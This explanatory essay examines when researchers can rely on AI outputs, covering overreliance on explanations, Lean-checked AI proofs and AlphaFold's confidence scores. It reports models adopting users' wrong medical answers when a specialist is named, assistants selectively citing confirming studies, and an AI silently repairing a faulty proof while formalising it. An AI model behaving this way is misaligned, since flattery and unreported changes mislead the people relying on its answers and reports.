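Assistants usually explain their answers, but the explanations usually don't help people notice when an answer is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

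Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations often fail because they don't make checking much easier. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated assistant, right 80% of the time, named an exit. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted, and when the assistant was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no notable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest ones. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") is harder to follow, and it helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer paid more.

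A simple version of this account fits on one line. Let s be the cost of solving the problem yourself, c the cost of checking the explanation, p the probability that the assistant is wrong, and L the loss if you accept a wrong answer. Accepting the answer unchecked then has an expected cost of pL. Suppose you always take the cheapest course and your checks always work. Without an explanation, you will accept the answer if pL is less than s. With an explanation, you will accept it only if pL is also less than c. So the explanation changes what you do only when

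c < pL < s.

In an easy maze, s is small and people solve the maze themselves. Suppose the epidemiologist would need five days to prove her lemma and one day to read the assistant's proof, and an undetected error would waste 20 days. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from not checking is two days, so she will read the proof if she has one. If the assistant is wrong only 3% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.6 days and she will skip the check, however clear the proof is. We should therefore expect people to check better assistants less, and they are justified in doing so as long as their estimate of p is about right.

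Explanations were easy to check in the mazes, because a highlighted path that crossed a wall always revealed the error. An assistant's written case for the wastewater method has no such visible sign of error. The epidemiologist could agree with every sentence and never learn that it left out the best study of the delay model. To find out, she would have to survey the literature, which is most of the work of answering the question herself. The account is also incomplete even for mazes, since Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help in the medium ones too.

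Other evidence fits the idea that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study that tried to make people think harder, for example by delaying the explanation. People followed fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

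Sources should help more than explanations, since a reader can look them up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or with an explanation that contradicted itself. Chanda's physicians could see the sources and still went wrong, probably because a passage can be about the right disease and drug without settling the question. Judging whether it proves the answer takes much of the knowledge that the physician was consulting the assistant for.

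### When the assistant agrees with you

Suppose the epidemiologist works out her own answer first and asks the assistant only for confirmation. Its agreement is good evidence only if it would probably have disagreed had she been wrong. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested what language models do when a user proposes a wrong answer to a medical question. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, adopted the wrong answer 5.9% of the time when it was attributed to a medical student and 16.7% when it was attributed to a specialist. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, also shifted most when the answer was attributed to a specialist. So a researcher who mentions her expertise when she asks about her own field makes the assistant's agreement less informative.

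Suppose again that a researcher is right 70% of the time and an assistant is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong 4.5% of the time. But suppose she states her answer first, and the assistant switches to it in one-sixth of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. The answers they agree on will then be wrong 10.5% of the time, as often as if they had shared errors from the start. So she should write her answer in her notebook before she asks, and not tell it to the assistant.

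An assistant that leans towards her view can mislead her without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who has a hypothesis, h*, and some data, d₀, and who gets a further example, d₁, from an assistant. She updates her belief in any hypothesis h in the standard way:

p(h | d₁, d₀) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀).

This is correct if d₁ is a fair sample of the world. If the assistant chose d₁ because it fits h*, she learns nothing new from it, but her confidence in h* rises anyway, and rises again with each further example. She can reason perfectly from the examples and still go wrong because she is mistaken about how they were chosen.

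For instance, the epidemiologist might mention that she favours wastewater monitoring and ask how well it has worked elsewhere. The assistant could reply with five real studies in which wastewater monitoring tracked an outbreak closely. She could look up all five, confirm that the assistant had described each one accurately, and still not know how many studies had the opposite result. She would learn more by asking for every published comparison of the two methods and then searching a database herself for any that were missing.

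## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

The epidemiologist could confirm every study the assistant described and still be misled about the wastewater method. Her lemma is an easier case, because a proof contains everything needed to judge whether it is correct. She does not have to read the proof if the assistant can write it in a form that a computer can check.

### How a proof assistant works

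A proof assistant, despite its name, is not an AI system. It is a program for writing mathematics in a language so precise that a computer can test every step. OpenAI and many mathematicians use one called Lean. Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
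  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. In English, if a and b are natural numbers, a is twice some number k, and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The last three lines are a proof script. It takes k and m from the assumptions, uses k + m as n, and calls omega, a routine for simple arithmetic, to show that a + b = 2(k + m).

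Lean turns the script into a proof term, a single expression that spells out every inference. Lean's logic treats each statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to work out the term's type, and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. A bug in omega would not make Lean accept a wrong proof, because the kernel checks whatever omega produces, and the same is true of a mistake by an AI system that writes the whole script.

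An author can cheat in Lean by using the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning, or by adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a platform for open research problems that allows only those three. The platform also builds the theorem from its own stored copy of the statement, so submitters cannot quietly change what they are proving.

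A researcher who accepts such a proof has to trust the kernel and the formal statement, but not the AI that wrote the proof. If the AI were wrong 99 times out of 100, the kernel would reject those 99 proofs, and the remaining one would be as good as any other. She still depends on the people who wrote the kernel, but the kernel is small and the same for every theorem, and she can check the proof again with a kernel that someone else wrote. So she isn't deferring to the AI, provided that she runs the check. The experiments with faulty assistants suggest that we shouldn't assume she will.

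Proofs that a computer can check used to take a lot of work, because people had to write them by hand. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal. By 2 October, AI systems had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of them.

### Getting the statement right

Suppose part of the epidemiologist's lemma is that her model never produces a negative backlog of unreported cases. The assistant writes infections and reports as natural numbers and defines the backlog as infections minus reports. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The formal statement is then true whatever her model does. The kernel accepts a one-line proof, but that proof doesn't show whether her model can produce a negative backlog.

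Experts make mistakes of this kind too. After people had written and reviewed the 50 formal statements from the *Annals*, the compilers asked AI systems to look for errors, and the systems found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the *Annals* paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. The same source reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October, about one for every seven statements.

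The audits are a good use of an assistant because a person can confirm each reported mistake by looking at it. *OpenFrontiers* used two AI reviewers for each statement. One compared it with the original source clause by clause, and the other tried to prove or refute it by exploiting loopholes. The second test would have exposed the backlog statement at once. The epidemiologist can ask for both tests, but she should also read the statement and the definitions it uses. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) notes that a reviewer can skip much of the surrounding proof machinery, so the reading may be short even when the proof is long.

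### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can blow up, or break down, in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it said formalized the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found an estimate in the paper that the code proves only in a weaker form.

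The estimate concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. Let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹F be the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For every m, the paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the Lean code proves

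‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper's proof needs control of m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean proof needs m + 5. The paper's proof splits F into waves of frequency k. Applying N⁻¹ can multiply a wave by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. Control of m + 4 derivatives of F makes the waves shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The resulting terms shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³, fast enough for their sum over two-dimensional frequencies to converge. The Lean proof uses a different sum, with a power of −4, so it needs one more derivative.

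This does not make the final theorem doubtful, because the weaker estimate is one step in the code and the kernel accepted all of the code. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code gives no assurance that it is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

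Such mismatches are easy to produce, because an AI system can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it, without having to follow the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof using the correct factors. A student who took Lean's acceptance as approval of the original factoring would have been mistaken.

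A researcher can therefore rely on the Lean proof when she cites the final theorem, if the formal statement is right. To use the estimate in her own work, she should take the version with five derivatives or check the paper's argument herself.

The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Formal proofs don't prevent this sort of confusion. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI released ten results in August, each with a formal proof, on problems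 where it said there had been no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Finding out whether a result is new takes a literature search, and whether it was worth proving has to be judged separately.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%.

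About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof, or around 156 if each family has one main result. Aryal compiled 96 of the Lean projects for *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which is some independent evidence that the formal proofs check. As of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. At least one formal statement is known not to match. *LeanReviewBench* points to a manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the formal version omits the requirement, as OpenAI's notes acknowledge. How much such an omission matters depends on where the requirement belongs, because dropping an assumption makes a theorem stronger, while dropping part of its conclusion makes it weaker.

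OpenAI says that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and it has promised corrections. It calls the manuscripts raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

It is hard to list the headline results in this group. The Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate hard problems, has a formal proof. It is less clear whether the claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 has one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed the release but looked at only part of the Lean coverage for that result. It also counted four or five families with formal proofs of companion results or supporting lemmas but not of the headline result, though this was a first-pass count and the survey did not build the files. Finding Lean files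 in a family is therefore not enough to conclude that the kernel has checked its headline result.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

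Mathematicians have otherwise offered expectations and first impressions more often than verdicts on particular proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

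Formal proofs don't bring understanding either. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said that humans apparently still understood almost none of the proofs, even though some came with Lean certificates. The formal versions may not help much, since Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's human-written main library. A researcher can thus be fully justified in believing a theorem without any idea why it is true. That is enough if she only needs to use the theorem, but not if she hopes to extend the method.

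### A thousand pages without a formal proof

Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces. One of the best-known open problems in mathematics asks, in part, for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's account of its model's solution to that part. The model had a written proof on 9 September, but OpenAI held it back until the formal version was complete on 16 October because the proof was long and complex.

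Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI then asked five physicists to assess the result. They checked that the formal version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, though they wrote of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They didn't need to, because they trusted the kernel and their own reading of the statement. They also published the code so that others could examine it.

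Someone handed only the written proof in September would have been in a much worse position. Suppose, for illustration, that each page has one chance in a thousand of containing a fatal error, independently of the others. A proof with n pages is then sound with probability 0.999ⁿ:

| Length of proof | No check | A referee finds and fixes four in five errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 99% | 99.8% |
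| 300 pages | 74% | 94% |
| 1,147 pages | 32% | 80% |

Length doesn't affect a formal proof in this way, because the kernel checks every step. The table overstates how reliable referees are, since they may not manage to read a whole proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee reported that a senior colleague couldn't follow one of the October manuscripts, even though it was on a problem he had long found interesting. Real errors also aren't independent. A model that misunderstands a technique may misuse it every time, and the sign error invalidated three manuscripts. On the other hand, when a proof contains an error, the theorem is often still true and the proof can be repaired.

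The model's track record would be a better guide than made-up error rates, but it is short. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an earlier internal model on ten unpublished research problems set by leading mathematicians. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that it solved five. That is a small sample from an older model, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish on these problems without expert review. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts in the October release in the first days. This 2.4% is a minimum, because hardly anyone had read the rest.

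The most useful record would come from OpenAI's attempts to formalize its own manuscripts, if it published how often the theorem turned out to be false and how often the proof needed repair. OpenAI would have to count repairs separately, because an AI translator can fix a mistake without mentioning it. The record might also show whether the manuscripts that still lack formal proofs are less reliable than the rest. If OpenAI tried to formalize them and failed, some of those attempts may have failed because the manuscripts are wrong.

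Another AI system's opinion adds little. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. It might have responded the same way to any startling claim. Asking it about the Unique Games proof, which the kernel has accepted, would help test this.

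For a typical manuscript without a formal proof, about 75% confidence that the main theorem is true seems reasonable. That is higher than the earlier model's score would suggest, because OpenAI published only a selection of its results and Sutherland expects most of them to hold up. Confidence should be lower for very long proofs and for conclusions that specialists had good reason to think false. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes a later example of such a conclusion, a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers about how fast computers can solve certain problems assume to be true.

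If the theorem has a 75% chance of being true, a researcher can mention it as probably true, but she shouldn't build on it without a further check. If she would waste 120 days should it turn out false, her expected loss is 30 days, so she can justify spending up to about 30 days getting a formal proof or an expert's reading. OpenAI says it will keep adding formal proofs to the collection, so she may do better to work on something else for a month and then look again.

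## Predicted protein structures: trusting a record without seeing the reasons

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives a biologist a position for every atom and a confidence score for each part, but no reasons that a person could follow. If she doubts a prediction, she can't look for a mistake in the argument, as a mathematician can with one of OpenAI's manuscripts. Biologists rely on these predictions all the time, and they are often right to, because outsiders have tested AlphaFold more thoroughly than most AI systems in science.

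### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, and biologists call each link a residue. In a cell the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do. Finding the order of the residues is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 170,000 structures in 2020, most of them from experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million.

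DeepMind built AlphaFold by training a neural network on the structures in that archive. The 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, also takes in the sequences of related proteins from other species. Two residues that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, and the network combines many such clues into one set of coordinates. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers DNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement.

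Engineers can inspect every number in the network, but nobody can turn those numbers into a rule that explains why a given sequence folds as it does. Philosophers call such a system opaque. Biologists can't check its answers against a theory either, because they know of no general principle that predicts how proteins fold.

### How AlphaFold earned its record

Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) competition has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. The main score is the percentage of residues within a cutoff distance of their correct positions, averaged over cutoffs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre).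 In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to experiment. John Jumper and colleagues, who built the system, reported in 2021 that its typical backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The next best method had an error of 2.8 Å.

This is close to Goldman's example of the eclipse. The assessors could not check the structures when the teams made their predictions, but could easily look them up afterwards. The answers also could not have been in the training data, whereas a researcher who tests an assistant on settled questions always has to worry that they were.

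However, CASP covers only proteins whose structures experimenters managed to solve, so proteins that are hard to crystallise or keep changing shape are rarer in the tests than in nature. Nobody outside the laboratories had seen the CASP structures when the predictions were made, so *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* seems to go too far in arguing that ordinary validation cannot establish reliability for structures that nobody has seen. But a biologist should still ask whether her protein is like the ones in the tests.

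### What the confidence score means

AlphaFold gives every residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The last four letters refer to a measure of accuracy, the local distance difference test, and the p stands for "predicted". To compute the true measure, one needs the experimental structure. For each residue, take its distances to the atoms around it, within 15 Å, and find the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Call these shares f₀.₅, f₁, f₂ and f₄. Then

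lDDT = 100 × (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄) / 4.

If a residue has 20 such distances, and the prediction gets 10 of them right to within 0.5 Å, 16 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å, the shares are 50%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and the residue's score is the average of these, 80. A new protein has no experimental structure to compare with, so part of the network estimates what the score would be. DeepMind trained that part on proteins with known structures.

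Rathkopf (2025) describes pLDDT in the main text of *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* as a measure of how well repeated predictions agree, but he correctly explains in a footnote that the network learned to predict its own error. The difference matters because repeated predictions can agree on the same mistake.

A score like this is useful only if it is calibrated. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than anything in the training data. The best-fitting line was

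lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so a chain with an average predicted score of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains could still lie well off the line.

The public AlphaFold database sorts scores into four bands. A score above 90 is "very high", and the prediction is usually good enough to show the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but the side chains may not be. Scores between 50 and 70 call for caution. Below 50, the predicted shape means little, and the residue often belongs to a stretch with no fixed shape.

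Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, who develop software for working out structures from experimental data, compared predictions with crystal structures. They used slightly different bands.

| pLDDT | Typical (median) error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | about 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | about 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | about 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | about 77% |

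About one in ten residues that AlphaFold predicts with "very high" confidence is still badly placed. Some of these errors occur because a whole section of the protein has the right shape but the wrong orientation, which pLDDT does not measure because it is based only on nearby atoms. AlphaFold gives a separate score for orientation, the predicted aligned error. For each pair of residues, it estimates how far off one would be if we aligned the prediction with the real protein at the other.

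### Which parts of a prediction to believe

Suppose a biologist wants to find a drug that inhibits a 400-residue enzyme. In the predicted structure, residues 1 to 180 form a compact block with scores above 90, residues 181 to 210 form a loose strand with scores around 40, and the rest form a second block with scores around 85. The predicted aligned error between the two blocks is large.

She can trust the overall shape of each block. She should ignore the path of the strand, even though a viewer program draws it as precisely as everything else, and conclude nothing about how the two blocks are positioned relative to each other. If she only wants to know whether the first block resembles a known family of enzymes, or where to cut the protein so that it will crystallise, the prediction is enough, because an error of 2 Å would not change the answer.

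A drug search requires more of the structure to be right. Suppose 12 residues line the pocket where the drug would bind, all scoring above 90. If each has a 10% chance of being more than 2 Å off and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are within 2 Å is 0.9¹², or 28%. In practice errors cluster, so the true figure is probably between 28% and 90%. If she puts it at 60%, and a distorted pocket would waste a 40-week search, her expected loss from going ahead is 16 weeks, so an experimental structure that took 12 weeks would be worth getting first.

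### Where the record does not reach

AlphaFold 3's developers warned that it "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions", the stretches of a protein with no fixed shape, which biologists call disordered regions. To reduce this, they also trained it on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which tends to draw such regions as long loose strands. Disordered regions also usually get low confidence scores, so a biologist who checks the scores has reason to doubt the structure shown there.

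She gets less warning about proteins that change shape. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that can adopt two different stable folds. In 94% of cases, it predicted one of the two folds and missed the other. Its confidence scores were moderate to high for 74% of the residues that switch, so they gave little sign that a second fold existed. The scores were accurate in a sense, since the predicted fold is real, but they don't support the conclusion that the protein always has that shape.

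AlphaFold 2 can also miss the effects of mutations. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) gave it the sequences of proteins with single-residue changes that, according to experiments, stop them from folding properly. It still predicted the normal fold, probably because changing one residue hardly alters the evidence from related species. This is Lange's first defeater, a question outside the domain in which people have validated the system, and it's easy to overlook because the input looks like any other sequence.

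The errors that should worry scientists most are those Rathkopf calls corrosive hallucinations, which change what researchers conclude and occur where researchers can't anticipate them. Invented structure in a disordered region is not corrosive, because the scores usually reveal it. The missed second folds were corrosive until somebody measured them. Biologists can now allow for the problem when they work on a family of proteins known to switch, but the scores won't reveal a switching protein that nobody has identified.

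### Instrument, expert or neither

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the grounds for trusting a thermometer, which most of its users don't understand either, don't carry over to deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold. A thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, and once we know the limits of that physical process, we can rely on it to continue as before. Galileo could trust his telescope without a theory of how lenses bend light for the same sort of reason. A computer simulation has no such physical link to its subject, but scientists know which equations it solves and why the method of solving them is sound. A trained network also lacks a physical link, and it computes a function learned from data, so nobody can say what principles the function follows or where they stop holding.

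Duede thinks the comparison with experts also fails. Like Hardwig, he holds that a physicist may take a theorem on a mathematician's word only because there is a proof that someone can read. With an opaque network, nobody can assess the reasons, if there are any. That leaves only the network's track record, and Duede thinks relying on it, which he calls brute induction, is insufficient. Several networks can do equally well on a test and then behave differently in use, and real data often contain more rare cases than a test set can cover. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) describes an unexpected failure in which a small printed patch, designed by researchers, made image classifiers label any scene containing it a toaster.

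Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such systems, on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe properly. He sees promise in experiments on the networks themselves.

Rathkopf replies that scientists using AlphaFold can rely on theory and confidence screening as well as its past success. He says that training penalised predictions that broke the laws of physics and chemistry, such as by placing atoms too close together, and that evidence for those laws is largely independent of the training data. Screening by confidence lets scientists set aside doubtful parts of a prediction before using the rest.

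The point about theory is weaker than it looks for AlphaFold 3, Rathkopf's main example. AlphaFold 2's training included penalties for physically impossible structures, but the developers of AlphaFold 3 reported that they could do without them in training. They do penalise some impossible arrangements when they rank finished predictions, and a biologist can check bond lengths herself. But a prediction can obey all the rules of chemistry and still have the wrong fold.

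The point about screening is stronger, but it still relies on induction. We trust a score above 90 because residues with that score have usually been in the right place. This track record is much better than a single average because the biologist can use it to see which parts of this particular prediction to doubt. She can also learn from the studies of mutations and fold-switching proteins which questions she shouldn't use the prediction to answer. Duede's objection still applies to a protein unlike any in the tests, so the more unusual her protein is, the less she should rely on the score.

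In later work Duede argues that AI belongs to the discovery stage of science, where it suggests ideas that experiments then justify. Rathkopf objects that scientists treat AlphaFold's structures as partly justified before anyone tests them, and in practice they do seem to. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* describes drug projects in which researchers feed predicted structures from the database into a program that designs molecules, then test the molecules in the laboratory but not the structures. Some of this may be reliance without belief, though. If the structure is wrong, the molecule will probably fail to bind, and the team, which had already accepted that risk, will find out in the laboratory. A biologist who publishes a claim about how an enzyme works because of its predicted shape has no such test to catch an error, so she needs grounds for believing the prediction.

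### Who answers for the answer?

Koskinen starts instead from the trust that Hardwig described among authors who could not check one another's work. On the view she defends, this must be trust in the full sense, the kind that can be betrayed, and only people who can take responsibility for their actions are fit to receive it. Scientists can still use instruments they don't understand, because somebody else understands them and can answer for them, but nobody understands an opaque network well enough to do that. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science works when it depends on such systems.

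*Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the journal *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. It argues that relying on an opaque system requires evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, rather than trust in it, and that trustworthy people must have carried out the tests. That seems right for AlphaFold, where the CASP assessors and the experimenters can vouch for its record without being able to explain the network. Medicine already works this way. Doctors knew that paracetamol reduces fever long before anyone could say exactly how, because people they trusted had tested it.

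The reply solves only part of Koskinen's problem. If the tests cover only structures of whole, unmutated proteins, no one has vouched for a claim about a mutant, however accurate the system is elsewhere. Some AI systems also have no outside assessors. If only the developer has tested a system, the people responsible for it are also selling it, and Goldman's advice about interests applies.

Other philosophers ask whether an AI system could be an epistemic authority. Rico Hauswald accepts that it could in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*. The usual objection is that authorities pass on their beliefs by telling people things, and AI systems have no beliefs or intentions. Hauswald replies that this is too narrow a picture of how people learn from authorities. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that AI systems can be experts, because expertise takes intellectual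 abilities that these systems don't have. But they argue that a person who has successfully made an AI system part of her own way of working can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at the University of Zurich summarises their view as allowing AI weak authority in certain contexts.

Éloïse Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes some philosophers' inference that AI and experts deserve the same blind trust because a layperson can't see into an expert's mind any more than into a network. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the comparison was never meant to show that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that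 AI may be a new case that belongs to both. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, reaches a similar view by considering measurement. She treats AI methods as instruments that learn, whose behaviour depends on their design, their training data and assumptions that nobody wrote down. She thinks they blur the line between instruments and agents without being agents in a strong sense.

### What turns on the label

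Whether an AI system counts as a testifier or an instrument affects how much to trust it before it has a track record. Part of the case for believing people by default is that they generally mean to tell the truth and answer for it when they don't. A new version of an AI system might deserve some belief on its first day if it were a testifier in that sense, but an instrument deserves none until somebody has calibrated it. The instrument view fits AlphaFold better. Before the 2020 results, nobody was obliged to believe its predictions, and afterward biologists had very good reason to believe many of them. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Sam Baron's argument that a sound inductive basis can make it appropriate to trust AI that nobody can explain. One can accept that argument and still hold that trust requires evidence of reliability first. Lange's rule of deferring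 by default is consistent with this, since it applies only once a system has a well-established advantage.

The label also affects how far a record extends. If a human structural biologist had predicted thousands of structures as accurately as AlphaFold, it would be reasonable to ask her what a mutation would do. She presumably got the structures right by understanding proteins, and that understanding should help with mutations too. AlphaFold's record doesn't justify the same inference, because it predicted folds very accurately and still gave the normal fold for mutated proteins that don't fold. So a biologist may call AlphaFold an authority on the shapes of ordinary proteins, provided she trusts it as she would an instrument, only in the ranges where it has been tested.

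Whether an untested prediction counts as scientific knowledge is a separate question. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares such a prediction to a lottery ticket. You can know that a ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning without knowing that it will lose, and similarly, a known success rate does not by itself give knowledge of one particular structure. The paper nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold produces knowledge, because science can possess a principle that no human has access to. A biologist can decide what to do without settling this, since a probability is enough to tell her whether to order a crystal structure. But when she writes up her work, she needs to report a predicted structure as a prediction, with its scores, so that readers can make the same judgment for their own purposes, which they can't do if she reports it as a finding.

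### What a general assistant lacks

A biologist could also ask a general assistant what her enzyme looks like or what the mutation does, and it would answer the second question as readily as the first. Tests of AlphaFold measure the one task people use it for, but no competition covers every question people can ask an assistant.

Its stated confidence is also much less dependable. Long Phan and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, and had each model give a confidence with every answer. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and combined the gaps into one calibration error. A model that always gave 90% confidence and was right 10% of the time would have an error of 80 points. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, all leading models in early 2025, each got fewer than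 one in ten questions right and had errors above 70 points. GPT-5, released that August, got about a quarter right and had an error of about 50 points.

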